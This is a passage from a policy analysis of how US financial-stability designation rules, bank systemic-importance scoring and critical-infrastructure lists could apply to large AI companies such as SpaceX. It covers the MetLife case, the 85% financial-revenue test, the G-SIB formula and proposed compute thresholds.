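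The Council designated Prudential, another large life insurer, in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. Its reasoning was much the same as for AIG. Policyholders might withdraw money at the same time, the insurer would have to sell assets quickly, and banks and other firms that had dealings with it would lose money. The Council's insurance expert voted against both designations. Life insurance customers seldom rush to withdraw their money all at once, as bank depositors sometimes do, because many would pay a penalty or lose tax benefits if they left early, and state regulators can halt withdrawals.

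MetLife sued and won. In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington found that the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without acknowledging the change. The guidance grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Three were for assessing how much harm a company's distress would do (size, interconnectedness and lack of substitutes), and three were for assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation). Collyer held that the Council had committed to assessing both, but had assumed that MetLife was in distress and assessed only the harm. She also found that it had not properly estimated how much MetLife's trading partners would lose.

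Collyer also objected that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about power plants in which the Supreme Court held that an agency deciding whether regulation was "appropriate" could not ignore its cost. The eleventh factor of section 113 also uses the word "appropriate". Collyer added that heavy new costs could themselves weaken a company.

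The Council's position on vulnerability had some merit, since few people in early 2007 would have called AIG likely to fail. But a judge was bound to hold the Council to guidance it had written itself. The government appealed, and the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018 before the higher court ruled. Collyer's opinion therefore does not bind other courts, although any company facing designation would certainly cite it.

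The Council voted to release AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. These releases are harder to explain than GE Capital's. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation. The Council published 66 pages of reasons for releasing it, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence either weighed against release or was redacted. The two-thirds rule was evidently not enough to protect these designations from a change of administration.

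No company has been designated since 2014. The Congressional Research Service suggests three possible explanations: no remaining company is dangerous enough, the council's members do not believe that designation helps, or designation has become politically impossible. It gives several reasons to take the last seriously. Only four companies were designated, so each could complain of being singled out. Three of them were insurers, and Congress had left insurance regulation to the states. The Federal Reserve also struggled to adapt bank rules to insurance and never finished its standards for designated insurers, so it could not explain what designation was supposed to achieve.

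An AI list would have some of the same weaknesses. It might contain five or six companies, all competing with one another and with companies just below the threshold for designation, and the agency in charge would be applying rules from another industry. The agency would probably need its rules ready before it designated any company.

### Four versions of the guidance

Section 113 has hardly changed since 2010, but the Council has repeatedly changed how it plans to apply the section. It made designation harder in 2019 under the first Trump administration and easier in 2023 under the Biden administration. In March 2026, under the second Trump administration, it proposed making designation harder again (Federal Register, 2026).

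| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fix the risky activity across the industry first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
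| Time to fix the problem before designation | None set | None set | None set | Generally 180 days |

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would first look for risky products or practices across the whole financial system and ask the agencies that already regulate them to act. It could send an agency a written notice and ask for a plan by a certain date. It would consider designating a company only if this failed.

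The argument for this order is that it treats competitors alike. If ten companies make the same kind of risky loan and the Council designates only one, borrowers may move to the other nine. The same reasoning applies to the mid-sized companies that have borrowed against AI chips.

But the Council can only recommend rules for an activity, whereas it can impose supervision on a company. It has used its formal power to recommend such rules once, for money market funds in 2012. The Congressional Research Service found that regulators had adopted almost no activity-based rules against systemic risk since 2019, when the Council first prioritized them. No financial agency regulates the building of data centers, so the Council could only suggest legislation to Congress, which has not acted on any of its recommendations so far.

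The cost-benefit test would be hard to apply. The Federal Reserve tailors its rules to a company after the Council designates it, so the Council would have to estimate the cost of rules that do not yet exist. For a company that resembles a bank, the Federal Register notice suggests using the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in. Nothing comparable exists for a company that rents out chips. The benefit is even harder to estimate, because it consists mostly of making a rare crisis less likely or less severe.

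To apply the test of likely distress, the Council would examine a company's leverage, short-term funding, exposure to falling asset prices and similar weaknesses, assuming that the economy and the financial industry were already under strain. It would not have to find that the company was reasonably likely to fail. This partly answers the objection that a regulator can never predict failures, though a company could still argue in court that the Council had overestimated its weaknesses.

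The 180 days would come after a preliminary review, in which the Council would tell a company or its regulators how to remove the danger. GE Capital's example suggests that some companies would rather change than be designated. Half a year is reasonable for a problem that builds up over years, such as too much borrowing, but it is a long time in a credit panic. The Council acknowledged that the new steps might delay its response to a threat that designation would have handled better.

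The proposal was not yet final in mid-July 2026, when Treasury staff presented the public comments and the Council said it would keep working on it, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on the budget and minutes at the Council's next reported meeting, on September 29, but none on the guidance. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, which would leave the 2023 guidance in force.

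The wording of the test may matter less than regulators' willingness to use it. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (CIGFO, 2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The Council's committee on designations never met in that period because nobody had selected a company for it to consider, even though its charter required quarterly meetings. The inspectors general suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

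The auditors found no fault with how the Council had carried out its duties, and most agencies told them that it could do so without the committee. But the auditors declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, since the Council was about to replace it. That guidance had also been in place for only eight months of the period audited, so the audit is weak evidence about it. The audit does show that nothing happened under either a strict or a lenient standard, or under administrations of either party.

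### The 85% test

All this applies only to a "nonbank financial company", which Congress defined narrowly. Under the U.S. Code, a company qualifies if it and its subsidiaries get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities, or if at least 85% of their assets relate to such activities. Bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve already supervises, and several kinds of exchange and clearing house fall under other rules.

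The Federal Reserve explains the calculation in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013). A company qualifies if it reaches 85% in either of its last two fiscal years. Financial activities include lending, insurance, investing for others, trading securities and transferring money. Processing or storing data also counts if the data are financial, banking or economic, so some of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn from banks could count as financial revenue. That is a small part of their total revenue, so they would fail the test, but a specialist that sold computing only to banks could pass.

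SpaceX is far below the 85% threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, its AI unit brought in 52% of revenue, Starlink and other connectivity 36%, and launches 12%. Selling internet access, advertising and rocket launches is not financial activity. The rule treats an equipment lease as lending only if the owner provides the money and leaves the running of the equipment to someone else. SpaceX operates its own data centers, so the computing it rents to Anthropic and Google does not qualify.

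Even if the Council counted Anthropic's fees as financial revenue, they would make up only about 25% of SpaceX's revenue. If none of its current revenue counted, SpaceX would have to add about $83 billion of financial revenue per quarter to bring the financial share to 85%, far more than JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, takes in.

AI companies come closer to meeting the asset test because of what the Federal Reserve counts as financial assets. It leaves cash out of the calculation but counts cash equivalents, such as Treasury bills close to repayment. It also presumes that money owed by customers and non-controlling stakes in other companies are financial assets, although a company can challenge both presumptions.

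SpaceX's $100 billion of cash and investments in mid-2026 included the proceeds of its share sale. Even if all of it counted as financial, the company would pass the test only if its other assets were worth $17.6 billion or less. It spent $30.8 billion on capital projects between January 2025 and March 2026. Ignoring depreciation, that spending limits the financial share to 76%, and counting older rockets, satellites and data centers would lower it further. The test uses year-end figures, and SpaceX has turned much more of its money into chips and buildings since mid-2026.

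A young AI developer might come closer to meeting the definition. If it had just raised a large sum, kept the money in Treasury bills and rented its computing from others, nearly all its assets might count as financial. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description better than any conglomerate does. The Council would still have to show that the company could threaten financial stability, and the company could fall outside the definition again by spending the money. The test does not measure what matters about AI, since it might cover a software company with large cash reserves but exclude a conglomerate that owns rockets and satellites.

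Some businesses that finance AI meet the definition. A private credit fund that lends to data center companies is a financial business, and so is a life insurer that buys the fund's loans. A company set up to buy chips with borrowed money and lease them to an AI developer for several years probably also qualifies, provided someone else runs the chips. CoreWeave doesn't qualify because it runs its own data centers, even though its debts caused the alarm of October 2026. The Council could therefore designate a large lender that stood to lose from an AI crash, but not the borrower whose failure would cause the loss.

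The Council can still study the borrower. Congress told it to look for risks to financial stability that arise outside finance as well as within it. The Council's working group on AI reported at the July 2026 meeting. The Council's proposed guidance covers the interruption of a critical service that financial firms cannot easily replace, a description that would fit a major cloud outage. The Council could warn about such a risk, ask banking regulators to make banks prepare for it, or recommend a new law.

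### Subsidiaries and evasion

A conglomerate as a whole can fail the 85% test while one of its subsidiaries passes, as GE Capital did. The same would be true of a lender or payments company inside an AI conglomerate. X announced in January 2025 that it would work with the card network Visa on X Money, a payments service. If X Money were in its own subsidiary and grew large enough to threaten the financial system, the Council could designate that subsidiary, and the designation would not cover Grok, Starlink or the rockets.

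Congress also anticipated that a company might hide its financial business inside a larger group to stay below 85%. Under the anti-evasion clause of section 113, two thirds of the Council, including the Secretary, can place a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision even if the company is not mainly financial. The Council must find that the company is organized or operates to evade the law and that its financial activities "would" pose a threat, where the ordinary test requires only "could". It must also report its reasons to Congress.

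The anti-evasion clause would not help with SpaceX. Musk combined a rocket company with an AI company, and there is no sign that anyone did so to evade financial supervision. Even if regulators found evasion, the clause would cover only the company's financial activities, which the Federal Reserve could require it to move into a separate holding company. The statute expressly leaves its other activities unsupervised. The U.S. Code allows a similar separation when a company designated in the ordinary way also has nonfinancial businesses.

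The clause also excludes a group's internal finances, including how it manages its own treasury and investments. So the Federal Reserve could not use the clause to stop SpaceX from using Starlink's profits to pay for idle chips.

### Payment and clearing utilities

Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act also lets the Council designate financial market utilities, the systems financial firms use to pay one another and complete their trades. One example is a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a contract so that each is protected if the other fails to pay. If it stopped operating, thousands of firms could be unable to settle what they owed, even if they all had enough money.

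The Council designated eight utilities in 2012, and the list has not changed since. They include the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the Options Clearing Corporation and CLS Bank, which settles foreign currency trades. Each kept its existing regulator, which sets stricter standards for managing risk and examines how well the utility meets them. In return, the utilities gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. A utility can contest its designation before the Council but cannot then challenge it in court, as a company designated under section 113 can.

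These designations caused much less trouble than the other four. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the focus on risk management and the similarity between the new rules and the old ones. It may also have helped that a clearing house can hardly deny that others depend on it, whereas MetLife could dispute almost every step of the argument for designating it. In both respects, a cloud or satellite service looks more like a clearing house than an insurer.

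In August 2019 two House Democrats, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to consider designating Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the leading cloud providers to banks, as financial market utilities. A month earlier Capital One, a large American bank, had disclosed that an intruder had taken data on about 106 million people from its storage on Amazon's cloud. Porter and Velázquez argued that banks depended on very few providers and could not easily replace them, so a failure at one could affect many banks at once.

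Their concern was reasonable, but the Capital One theft was not the best example of it. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall at one bank, and Amazon's cloud kept working for everyone else. The outage of October 2025, which disrupted Venmo and customers of Lloyds Bank, is a better example. The Council did not designate any of the three companies.

It would have had difficulty doing so. The law defines a utility as someone who manages or operates a multilateral system for transferring, clearing or settling payments or other financial transactions. Amazon rents computers to companies that run such systems, but it does not decide who may join them, match the payments or guarantee the trades. A court would probably be skeptical of the argument that a provider "operates" a clearing system if all of the system's software runs on its machines, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told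 judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Designation would also have given Amazon privileges at the Federal Reserve designed for institutions that handle other people's payments.

Title VIII does give regulators limited power over companies that serve a designated utility. When another company performs a service integral to the utility, the utility's regulator may examine that service as if the utility performed it in-house. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's parent agreed in 2021 to move its technology to Google Cloud over ten years. As the move proceeds, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the exchange, can examine how Google runs the systems behind the exchange's clearing house. The commission cannot use that power to examine how much Alphabet is borrowing for AI, or what would happen to the millions of Google Cloud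 customers unconnected to futures trading.

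## How systemic importance could be measured for AI companies

Bank regulators measure systemic importance with a published formula. Each November the Financial Stability Board uses it to update the list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Nobody has an equivalent formula for AI companies, although several people have proposed simpler tests. The bank formula is a useful starting point because its designers had to decide what to count, how much weight to give each item and what score makes a bank systemically important.

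### How regulators score banks

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, have applied since 2021. The Committee is an international group of bank supervisors. Its score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy and ignores how likely the failure is. Five categories count for 20% each:

- **Size:** the bank's total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised to lend
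- **Interconnectedness:** what other financial firms owe the bank, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued
- **Substitutability:** the payments it processes, the assets it looks after for clients, the share and bond issues it underwrites, and its trading volume
- **Complexity:** its privately negotiated derivatives, its hardest-to-value assets, and the securities it holds for trading or sale
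- **Cross-border activity:** what people abroad owe the bank and what it owes them.

That makes 13 indicators. For each one, supervisors compare the bank with a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add:

Indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for the whole sample)

Multiplying by 10,000 turns the share into basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The indicators in each category are then averaged, with underwriting and trading volume counting half as much as the other two substitutability indicators. The final step is:

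Total score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5

Substitutability can contribute no more than 500 to that sum. The Basel Committee's 2019 version of the rules illustrates this cap with a hypothetical bank. The bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so it scores 250 for size. It scores 208.3 for interconnectedness, 391.7 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. It also looks after a fifth of all client assets, which takes its substitutability score to about 837, and the cap reduces this to 500. The five scores add up to 1,412.5, which gives an overall score of 283 after dividing by five and rounding. Without the cap, the overall score would have been 350.

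A bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), and higher scores bring higher capital requirements. The thresholds are from the Bank for International Settlements, and the 2026 bank counts are from Yicai's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
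| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The cap therefore moves the invented bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2. The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. But 500 points in one category add only 100 to the total, which is below the cutoff, so a company that processed every payment in the world and did nothing else on a large scale would not be a G-SIB unless supervisors overrode the formula. An AI score with the same cap would understate the importance of companies like SpaceX, whose rockets have few substitutes.

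Scoring by shares also fails to capture growth across the whole industry. If every bank doubled its lending and borrowing, all the scores would stay the same. Spending on AI infrastructure is growing very quickly at all the largest companies, so a relative score could stay flat while the risk to lenders rose. A score can rank companies, but regulators would need a separate measure of how much the whole industry had borrowed.

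Weighting the categories equally is also a choice. The Federal Reserve adopted the same five categories for American banks, but added a second calculation that replaced substitutability with reliance on short-term funding, because banks that depend on such funding had proved fragile in 2008 (Federal Register, 2015). Each bank had to meet whichever requirement was higher under the two calculations.

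### Early proposals for technology companies

The idea of designating technology companies as systemically important gained attention after a hack of Twitter in July 2020. The hackers phoned employees, posed as the company's IT staff and took over about 130 accounts, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk, to advertise a bitcoin scam. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because it regulates cryptocurrency companies. The hackers stole only about $118,000, but the department worried about what a more ambitious attacker could have done to markets or an election. It recommended that a body modeled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate systemically important social media companies, and that a dedicated regulator supervise their security.

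That test would have covered Twitter and Facebook, and it would now cover SpaceX because SpaceX owns X. But that is the wrong reason to cover SpaceX, because X is among its least essential services. The test would also miss cloud companies and AI developers that don't own a social network.

Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution made a broader case in *The Tech Industry Needs Regulation for Its Systemically Important Companies*, which Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2021) selected for *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4*. A test for the whole technology industry could cover Amazon's cloud or Google's search engine as well as social networks. Regulators would still have to define "systemically important", including whether a popular service that people could live without for a month should count. Both proposals predate ChatGPT, so neither had to cover companies whose main product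 is a general-purpose AI model.

New Consensus, an American think tank, goes into more detail. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* is mainly a plan for taking over failed companies, but it first has to say which companies it covers. It calls them Systemically Important Technology Institutions. A new council, made up of the heads of a proposed technology resolution agency, the Treasury, and the federal agencies for competition, communications and cybersecurity, would choose them by four criteria:

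- Healthcare, energy, finance or government depends on the company's software or services.
- No available alternative could take on its customers if it failed.
- Its systems are closely integrated with financial operations such as fraud detection, lending decisions or trading.
- Its market value, user base or computing capacity exceeds a set threshold.

These criteria are a much better guide to how disruptive losing a company would be than the number of people who use its app. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably meet all four through their cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic might, depending on how quickly their business customers could switch to another model. SpaceX meets the first two through its rockets and Starlink, and any plausible threshold for market value would cover it. But the proposal doesn't make clear whether a company must meet every criterion. If so, SpaceX would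 not be designated, because it has no obvious role in fraud detection or trading.

New Consensus does not give figures for the size threshold for AI companies. It is much more precise about banks, covering any with more than $250 billion in assets, any existing G-SIB, and any whose failure would remove more than 30% of lending capacity in its main region. The regional test would be worth adapting because a worldwide average would hide local dependence. Starlink, for example, has a small share of the world's internet connections but may provide most of the usable broadband in a remote district.

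### Counting compute

Greg Jensen of Bridgewater has proposed a much simpler test. In an interview with The Information, dated September 17, 2026 on Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page, he compared the largest holders of AI compute to systemically important banks. He would put any company with more than about 5% of US or world compute under extra supervision, according to Yang Chen's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*. He was also open to limiting how much compute one company may hold, as some financial markets limit the size of a trader's position.

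Bridgewater has since lobbied policymakers from both US parties on AI. HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) notes that the hedge fund also invests in the industry and could gain if the public accepted AI more readily. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, although the rule would also burden some of the companies that such funds invest in.

The 5% threshold is easy to explain and keeps the list short, since fewer than 20 companies can each hold more than 5% of the same total. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would almost certainly exceed it.

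SpaceX is harder to classify. It expects to spend about $70 billion on capital projects this year, and roughly $56 billion of that seems to be for AI. This is 7.4% of the combined total when added to the $700 billion that Ramzanali gives for the five largest cloud spenders. SpaceX's share would fall below 5% if worldwide AI investment exceeded $1.1 trillion, which is possible once Chinese companies and neoclouds are included. Its share of installed compute is probably lower than its share of new spending, because its rivals have been building for longer.

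Regulators would also have to decide how to count compute that one company owns and another uses. SpaceX owns the chips that Anthropic rents from it, but Anthropic decides what to run on them. Counting chips only for their owner would leave most of the compute Claude depends on out of Anthropic's total, while counting them only for their user would leave the rented chips out of SpaceX's. It would be better to count them for both companies, even though the shares would then add up to more than 100%.

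Compute share is a reasonable measure of who could train the most powerful models or cut off a competitor, but a poor measure of who else an outage would harm. The fault at Amazon in October 2025 began in an ordinary database service that had little to do with AI chips. Compute share also leaves out rockets and satellites. And a neocloud such as CoreWeave might stay below 5% of compute yet owe enough to hurt its lenders badly if it defaulted.

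### Spending and training thresholds

Spending is easier to audit than compute. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend heavily on frontier AI research, instead of regulating individual models. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would probably cover every company competing to build frontier models, including Meta and SpaceX. SpaceX's AI unit would pass that threshold in less than a week at its third-quarter rate of spending if the rule also counted data centers.

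A spending test can help spot financial trouble, because a company that spends on this scale can hurt chipmakers, builders and lenders if it stops. But spending often peaks before customers come to depend on a service. A satellite company that has finished its network might spend little for several years while hospitals and ships come to rely on it. A fixed dollar threshold would also need regular updates as the cost of AI research changes.

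Some laws already use training compute as a threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a lower compute threshold.

A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

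Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text used to train it. Training a model that uses one trillion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations, which would put it just over California's threshold. Later training on practice problems adds more operations.

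The threshold would cover the leading developers, whether or not they own any infrastructure. It would miss a cloud company that only hosts other companies' models, and a developer that trained a capable model cheaply by using a stronger model's outputs. It also does not depend on the number of customers, so a developer could cross it with a model that nobody had used yet.

### Dangerous models and indispensable companies

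Training-compute thresholds are poor measures of dependence because their designers meant them to address a different problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for outside testers to examine models above a compute threshold for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His proposal concerns what a model could do if people misused it or it acted on its own, rather than how much others depend on it.

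A model can be dangerous even if nobody depends on it. If a small laboratory released a model that gave working instructions for making a pathogen, the laboratory's bankruptcy the next day would disrupt almost nobody, but the model would still be a serious threat. The database service that failed at Amazon posed no such danger, yet its failure disrupted banks and messaging apps.

The remedies can conflict, because a government that fears a model wants to be able to have it shut down quickly, while customers of an essential service want assurance that this can't happen. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls in June 2026 was a small example, in which a security measure interrupted a commercial service. If hospitals had depended on those models, officials would have had to weigh the danger of keeping them running against the harm an outage would cause.

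Jensen's proposal mixes two concerns, dangerous models and indispensable companies. Bridgewater compares large holders of compute with banks, but it also wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about safety risks in new models. Those interviews would make sense at a small laboratory with a dangerous model but would be irrelevant at a company that only rents out servers. Separate lists for the two concerns would be clearer, and a company such as SpaceX or Alphabet could appear on both.

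### An illustrative score

A score for an AI company's systemic importance could combine its share of compute, the critical services that depend on the company, the time needed to switch to another supplier, the financial links between the group's units, and its international reach. The table applies these measures to three hypothetical companies, using invented numbers and scales. Company A owns rockets, satellites and an AI developer, company B owns a large cloud business and an AI developer, and company C develops AI on rented compute.

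| Measure | Earns 100 points | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute owned | 25% | 6%: 24 points | 20%: 80 points | 1%: 4 points |
| Critical services that would stop within a day, from a list of 50 | All 50 | 15: 30 points | 35: 70 points | 10: 20 points |
| Average time those services need to switch supplier | 12 months | 9 months: 75 points | 6 months: 50 points | 3 months: 25 points |
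| Share of group debt that lenders could claim from more than one unit | 100% | 80%: 80 points | 20%: 20 points | 10%: 10 points |
| Countries where a critical service depends on the company | 200 | 120: 60 points | 100: 50 points | 60: 30 points |

Suppose that a company needs 50 points to be designated. With equal weights, A's score is (24 + 30 + 75 + 80 + 60) ÷ 5, or about 54. The result depends heavily on the weights:

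| Weights | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 54 | 54 | 18 |
| Compute 40%, the rest 15% each | 46 | 61 | 14 |
| Links between units 40%, the rest 15% each | 60 | 46 | 16 |
| Dependent services and switching time 35% each, the rest 10% each | 53 | 57 | 20 |

A and B tie when the weights are equal. The rocket and satellite company falls below the threshold if compute gets more weight, as does the cloud company if internal links get more, even though neither business has changed. C stays well below the threshold under all three weightings. The score therefore separates companies that clearly matter from those that matter much less, but it cannot settle close cases. No large AI conglomerate has failed yet, so regulators cannot estimate the right weights from past failures. They would have to choose weights according to the harm they most wanted to prevent, and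 defend that choice in court.

The last set of weights seems best for preventing interruptions, because it gives priority to outsiders who could not quickly replace a lost service. Links between units matter more for financial failure. Lenders' claims across a group help show whether losses in the AI business could spread to the satellite business, but not how many people need the satellites.

The score also has a flaw that better weights would not fix. Suppose company A takes on another 15 critical services, each of which could switch supplier in one month. It gains 30 points for the number of services that depend on it, but loses 33 for switching time because the average falls from nine months to five. With equal weights, its total falls from 53.8 to 53.1, although its failure would now do more harm.

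A better method is to add up the time each dependent service needs to switch, so that new customers can only increase the total. Company A started with 15 services at nine months each, or 135 service-months, and the new customers raise that to 150. Company B has 210 and company C has 30. The bank score similarly adds up amounts of money, so a bank cannot lower its score by taking on more business.

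Counting services equally is still crude, because people can wait a week for a tax office's website to be restored, but not for an ambulance dispatch system. Regulators could weight each service by how many people an outage would affect and how soon it would harm them. That would be more accurate, but it would give companies more to dispute.

### Getting the data

Banks with more than €200 billion of exposures must publish all 13 indicators. The Basel Committee also publishes the sample totals, so a bank can calculate how a planned change would affect its score. No comparable data exist for AI companies.

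SpaceX's filings include its capital spending, the approximate power of its data centers, and the number of Starlink subscribers and markets. This is enough for a rough estimate of SpaceX's share of compute, but it doesn't show how many hospitals or emergency services have no connection other than Starlink. Critical services don't necessarily depend on Starlink in every market where it operates.

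A cloud or satellite company such as SpaceX can see its customers' accounts and traffic, but often cannot tell what would happen if the traffic stopped. Some people depend on it through another company, as Venmo's users depended on Amazon. Regulators would probably learn more by asking hospitals, utilities and payment companies which suppliers they could not do without. They would also need to test estimates of how long switching would take, since a contract with a backup supplier is weak evidence if nobody has tried to move the work.

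Some of the data would have to stay secret. A public map of which emergency services rely on which data center would help an attacker, and much of what Starshield does for the US government is presumably classified. But if the scores were secret too, a company could not easily challenge its own, and outsiders could not check whether officials had treated its rivals the same way. Regulators could publish the totals and the formula, and show each company only its own detailed results.

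Old data would be a bigger problem for AI companies than it is for banks. The G-SIB list published each November uses data from the end of the previous year. This delay seldom matters in banking, where the 2026 list had the same 29 names as the one before and only BNP Paribas and MUFG changed buckets. But an AI list with the same timetable would have scored SpaceX in November 2026 as it was in December 2025, two months before it bought xAI.

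The Basel rules let supervisors adjust a bank's score for something the indicators don't capture, such as a major restructuring, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can check. To guard against favoritism, the rules require a stronger justification from a bank's home supervisor for lowering the requirement the formula produces than for raising it. An international AI list would need a similar safeguard, since the United States and China would each have reasons to be lenient with their own companies.

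### Staying under the line

Any published threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Banks do this by "window dressing", or shrinking certain positions just before regulators measure them. The Basel Committee found that banks made sizeable adjustments around year-end, especially in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the Committee preferred daily averages to monthly or quarterly ones.

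Averaging would help less with AI companies, because a company cannot get rid of a data center for one night in December. It could, however, arrange for someone else to own one. New Consensus describes a $27 billion loan the investment firm Blue Owl took out to build a data center for Meta. Meta's lease payments support the loan, but the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. If a test counted only the compute a company owned, Meta could use the whole building without adding to its share. Similarly, Musk could place new chips in Tesla, which is outside SpaceX's legal group. Regulators could respond by counting compute that a company owns, rents or has the right to use, along with compute held by companies under common control.

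Developers could also avoid thresholds based on training compute. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Regulators could count all the compute that went into a family of related models, but they would need access to the developer's records.

Buckets weaken a bank's incentive to avoid a higher score, because moving from the first bucket to the second requires only half a percentage point more capital. Jensen's 5% line has no such steps, so a company at 4.9% could have a strong incentive not to buy a few more chips. Lines at, say, 3%, 5% and 10%, with duties that increased at each, would weaken that incentive.

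A company can stay below a threshold without evasion. If company A paid for backup connections and cut the average switching time for its 15 critical services from nine months to three, its total would fall from 135 service-months to 45. The company would be easier to replace, which is what regulators would want. If it instead lowered its score by moving chips to an affiliate, its customers would be just as exposed as before.

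## Designation of critical suppliers and infrastructure

Several governments already designate companies, financial or not, because others depend on them. The United States has a list of Systemically Important Entities, the European Union oversees critical technology suppliers to its financial industry, and the United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". All three suit a cloud or satellite company better than the Dodd-Frank Act does. The EU's similar-sounding labels, "gatekeeper" and AI model "with systemic risk", concern market power and model capability rather than dependence.

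### The US list of Systemically Important Entities

American officials have been trying to list the country's most important infrastructure for more than twenty years, and the early attempts went badly. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate vital assets. Its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Congress then required a shorter, classified list. That list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and other users told government auditors it was of little use.

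A list of assets would work especially badly for an AI conglomerate. For example, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide in July 2025, even though the network could have lost any one of its satellites without customers noticing.

In 2013, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 moved the focus toward companies. Section 9 required the Department of Homeland Security to identify each year any infrastructure where a cyberattack could cause catastrophic regional or national damage. Officials came to call the owners "Section 9 entities". The order excluded commercial information technology products and consumer technology services, which left out much of what AI companies now sell.

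The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink cyber defense, later wanted a list with legal force. According to IST, a security think tank, the commission coined the term "systemically important critical infrastructure". Representatives John Katko and Abigail Spanberger introduced the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (2021) in the U.S. House of Representatives to create the list, but Congress did not pass it.

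Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), started a list of critical infrastructure without waiting for Congress. PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It* reported that only Congress could attach "benefits and burdens" to being on the list. An official quoted by Executive Gov (2021) conceded that CISA could not penalize companies that neglected their defenses. In recommendations published by CISA (2023), advisers wanted the new list to replace the Section 9 process so that companies would not face two overlapping processes.

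President Biden made the list official policy in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). It defines Systemically Important Entities as organizations that own, operate or control infrastructure whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA chooses them with help from the agencies responsible for each of 16 sectors, such as energy and communications. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum does not specify a method for choosing them.

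The list is secret and also serves as the Section 9 list, according to the law firm Freshfields. Nobody outside government can therefore be certain whether SpaceX is on it, but its absence would be surprising given its national security launches and Starshield.

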